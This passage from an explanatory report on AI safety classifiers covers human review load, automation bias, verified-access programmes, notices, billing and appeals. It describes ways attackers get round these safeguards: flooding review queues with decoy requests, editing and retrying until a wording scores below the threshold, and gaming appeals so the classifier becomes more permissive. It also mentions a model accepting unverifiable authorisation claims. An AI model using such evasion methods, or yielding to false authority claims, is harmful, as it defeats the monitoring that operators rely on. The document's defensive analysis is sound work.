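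Much review takes place after the model has answered. In Anthropic's self-assessment method, Zhang and colleagues have Claude give each conversation a priority score for human review, the type of harm, and a one-sentence explanation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated high-priority. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would still produce about 10,000 false alarms, so reviewers need the priority score to decide where to start. They can't withdraw an answer that the user has already read, but they can act against the account and find patterns that appear only across multiple conversations.

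The number of reviews needed also depends on how well a model's confidence identifies its mistakes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for AI agents that audit medical records. Each agent gives a verdict with a stated confidence, and the system passes some verdicts to a clinician. Without human review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet a target of 76% reliability with statistical support, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. These figures are only a rough guide to the load on safety reviewers, because medical audits differ from content moderation.

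Reviewers also make mistakes, and they would disagree about some borderline cases. In the DICES dataset, described earlier, specialists and ordinary raters reached different verdicts on a third of conversations. Having a second reviewer check each case can reveal such disagreement, but it doubles the work.

Human reviewers may also defer to the classifier's verdict, a tendency known as automation bias. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 300 of 1,000 borderline cases, and a reviewer who judges independently is right 90% of the time. The reviewer corrects 270 of the 300 mistakes but wrongly overturns 70 of the 700 correct verdicts, which leaves 100 errors. If the reviewer instead accepts the classifier's verdict without thought in half of the cases, 200 errors remain.

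Reviewers' deference to the classifier can also make its scores look better calibrated than they are, because operators treat reviewers' decisions as the correct labels. Operators can limit this problem by hiding the classifier's verdict until the reviewer has decided, at least for a random sample of cases. A written explanation like the one in Anthropic's self-assessment may speed up reviews, but it could also make reviewers more likely to defer.

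An attacker can exploit reviewers' limited capacity by filling the queue. Suppose reviewers can handle 200 cases a day and normally receive 200. The attacker uses many accounts to send 1,800 harmless requests a day, worded to look doubtful, so reviewers can see only a tenth of the queue. If they choose cases at random, a system that allows unreviewed requests lets through about nine tenths of the harmful requests in the queue, while one that refuses them turns away about nine tenths of the legitimate users.

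If an attacker floods the review queue with decoy requests, sorting by score helps only if the decoys score lower than the real attack. Limiting requests per account and grouping similar ones protect the queue better, because one decision can then cover hundreds of cases. A fallback is a sensible default for cases that reviewers don't reach, since it limits the damage from both false positives and false negatives.

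Review also reduces privacy. Anthropic required all Fable 5 traffic, including business customers' traffic, to be kept for 30 days, partly to study new attacks and false alarms. ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a private reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations under this rule. In September, Anthropic announced a system in which business customers store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. A customer's reviewers may know that an employee is working on an authorised investigation, which Anthropic's reviewers could not tell from the text. But they would be a weak check if their own organisation were misusing the model.

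### Access for verified professionals

When harmful and legitimate users send the same words, information about the sender can separate them. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 people who sent an identical request intended harm, so everyone got a score of 0.2. Suppose that a verification programme admits 400 of the 800 legitimate users and, by mistake, 2 of the 200 others:

| Group | Legitimate users | Harmful users | Probability of harm |
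|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Not verified | 400 | 198 | 33% |

With the costs used for the fallback above, the system should now allow the request from verified users and fall back for everyone else. The 400 legitimate users without verification look more suspicious than before, because many other legitimate users have left the unverified group. They probably include students, independent researchers and people in countries the programme doesn't cover.

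The two harmful users who passed the check get the model's full help, as would anyone who stole a verified account, so verified accounts still need monitoring. Checking the account is still safer than relying on the model to judge a user's claim in the prompt, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

Anthropic has separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. At the September release, the cybersecurity programme offered some Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions, and the company planned to add its Mythos models. The life-sciences programme, in partnership with the US government, had enrolled its first participants for Mythos 5.1, which was available only to a set of US organisations. OpenAI opened a comparable cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026.

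### Notices, appeals and what attackers learn

A notice tells harmless users why an answer was weak or missing, but it also shows an attacker whether an attempt worked. Anthropic's help page says that editing the previous message before retrying often helps, and an attacker searching for a wording that scores below the threshold would also edit and retry. The API can reveal more than the apps because it may name the category of classifier that fired.

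Hiding the intervention does not reliably keep attackers from noticing it. They can recognise a refusal without a notice, and can often detect a weaker answer by comparing it with another model's or testing whether it works. Honest users have less reason to run such tests. Anthropic had also accepted visible notices for cybersecurity and biology, where it feared the most serious misuse, which weakens the case for hiding interventions in AI development work.

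Operators can also limit what attackers learn by disclosing that a classifier fired and its broad category, but withholding the score and the phrase that raised it. They can watch for accounts that send many variants of a blocked request, and they can charge for attempts. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic did not bill requests blocked before any output, as Bricken and colleagues explain. According to its help page, Anthropic now bills such requests when its biology, distillation or AI development classifiers block them. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks and that these categories have the lowest false-positive rates.

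The charge does little to deter some attackers. At Fable's list price of $10 per million input tokens, 1,000 attempts of 2,000 tokens each cost $20. A harmless user whose single request includes 500,000 tokens of documents would pay $5 if it were flagged by mistake. The charge is a greater burden on large campaigns, especially distillation, which can involve thousands of accounts.

Users can report a wrongly blocked request to Anthropic, which says the reports help it narrow the safeguards. A report does not by itself release the blocked answer, but someone with a legitimate need can retry, use the weaker model or apply for verified access.

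If a person reviewed appeals later, attackers would get feedback much more slowly than they would from instant retries, and each decision would provide a label for a case the classifier had flagged. These labels would not be a random sample, because users complain about false alarms but have no reason to report that the system answered a harmful request. A classifier retrained only on appeals would therefore become steadily more permissive, and attackers could submit appeals to push it in that direction.

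Operators need a separate way to learn about misses, the harmful requests that a classifier allows. Anthropic started a programme for security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5, and proposed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate them on four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. An operator can also review random samples of allowed traffic, which would reveal ordinary misses that nobody was looking for.
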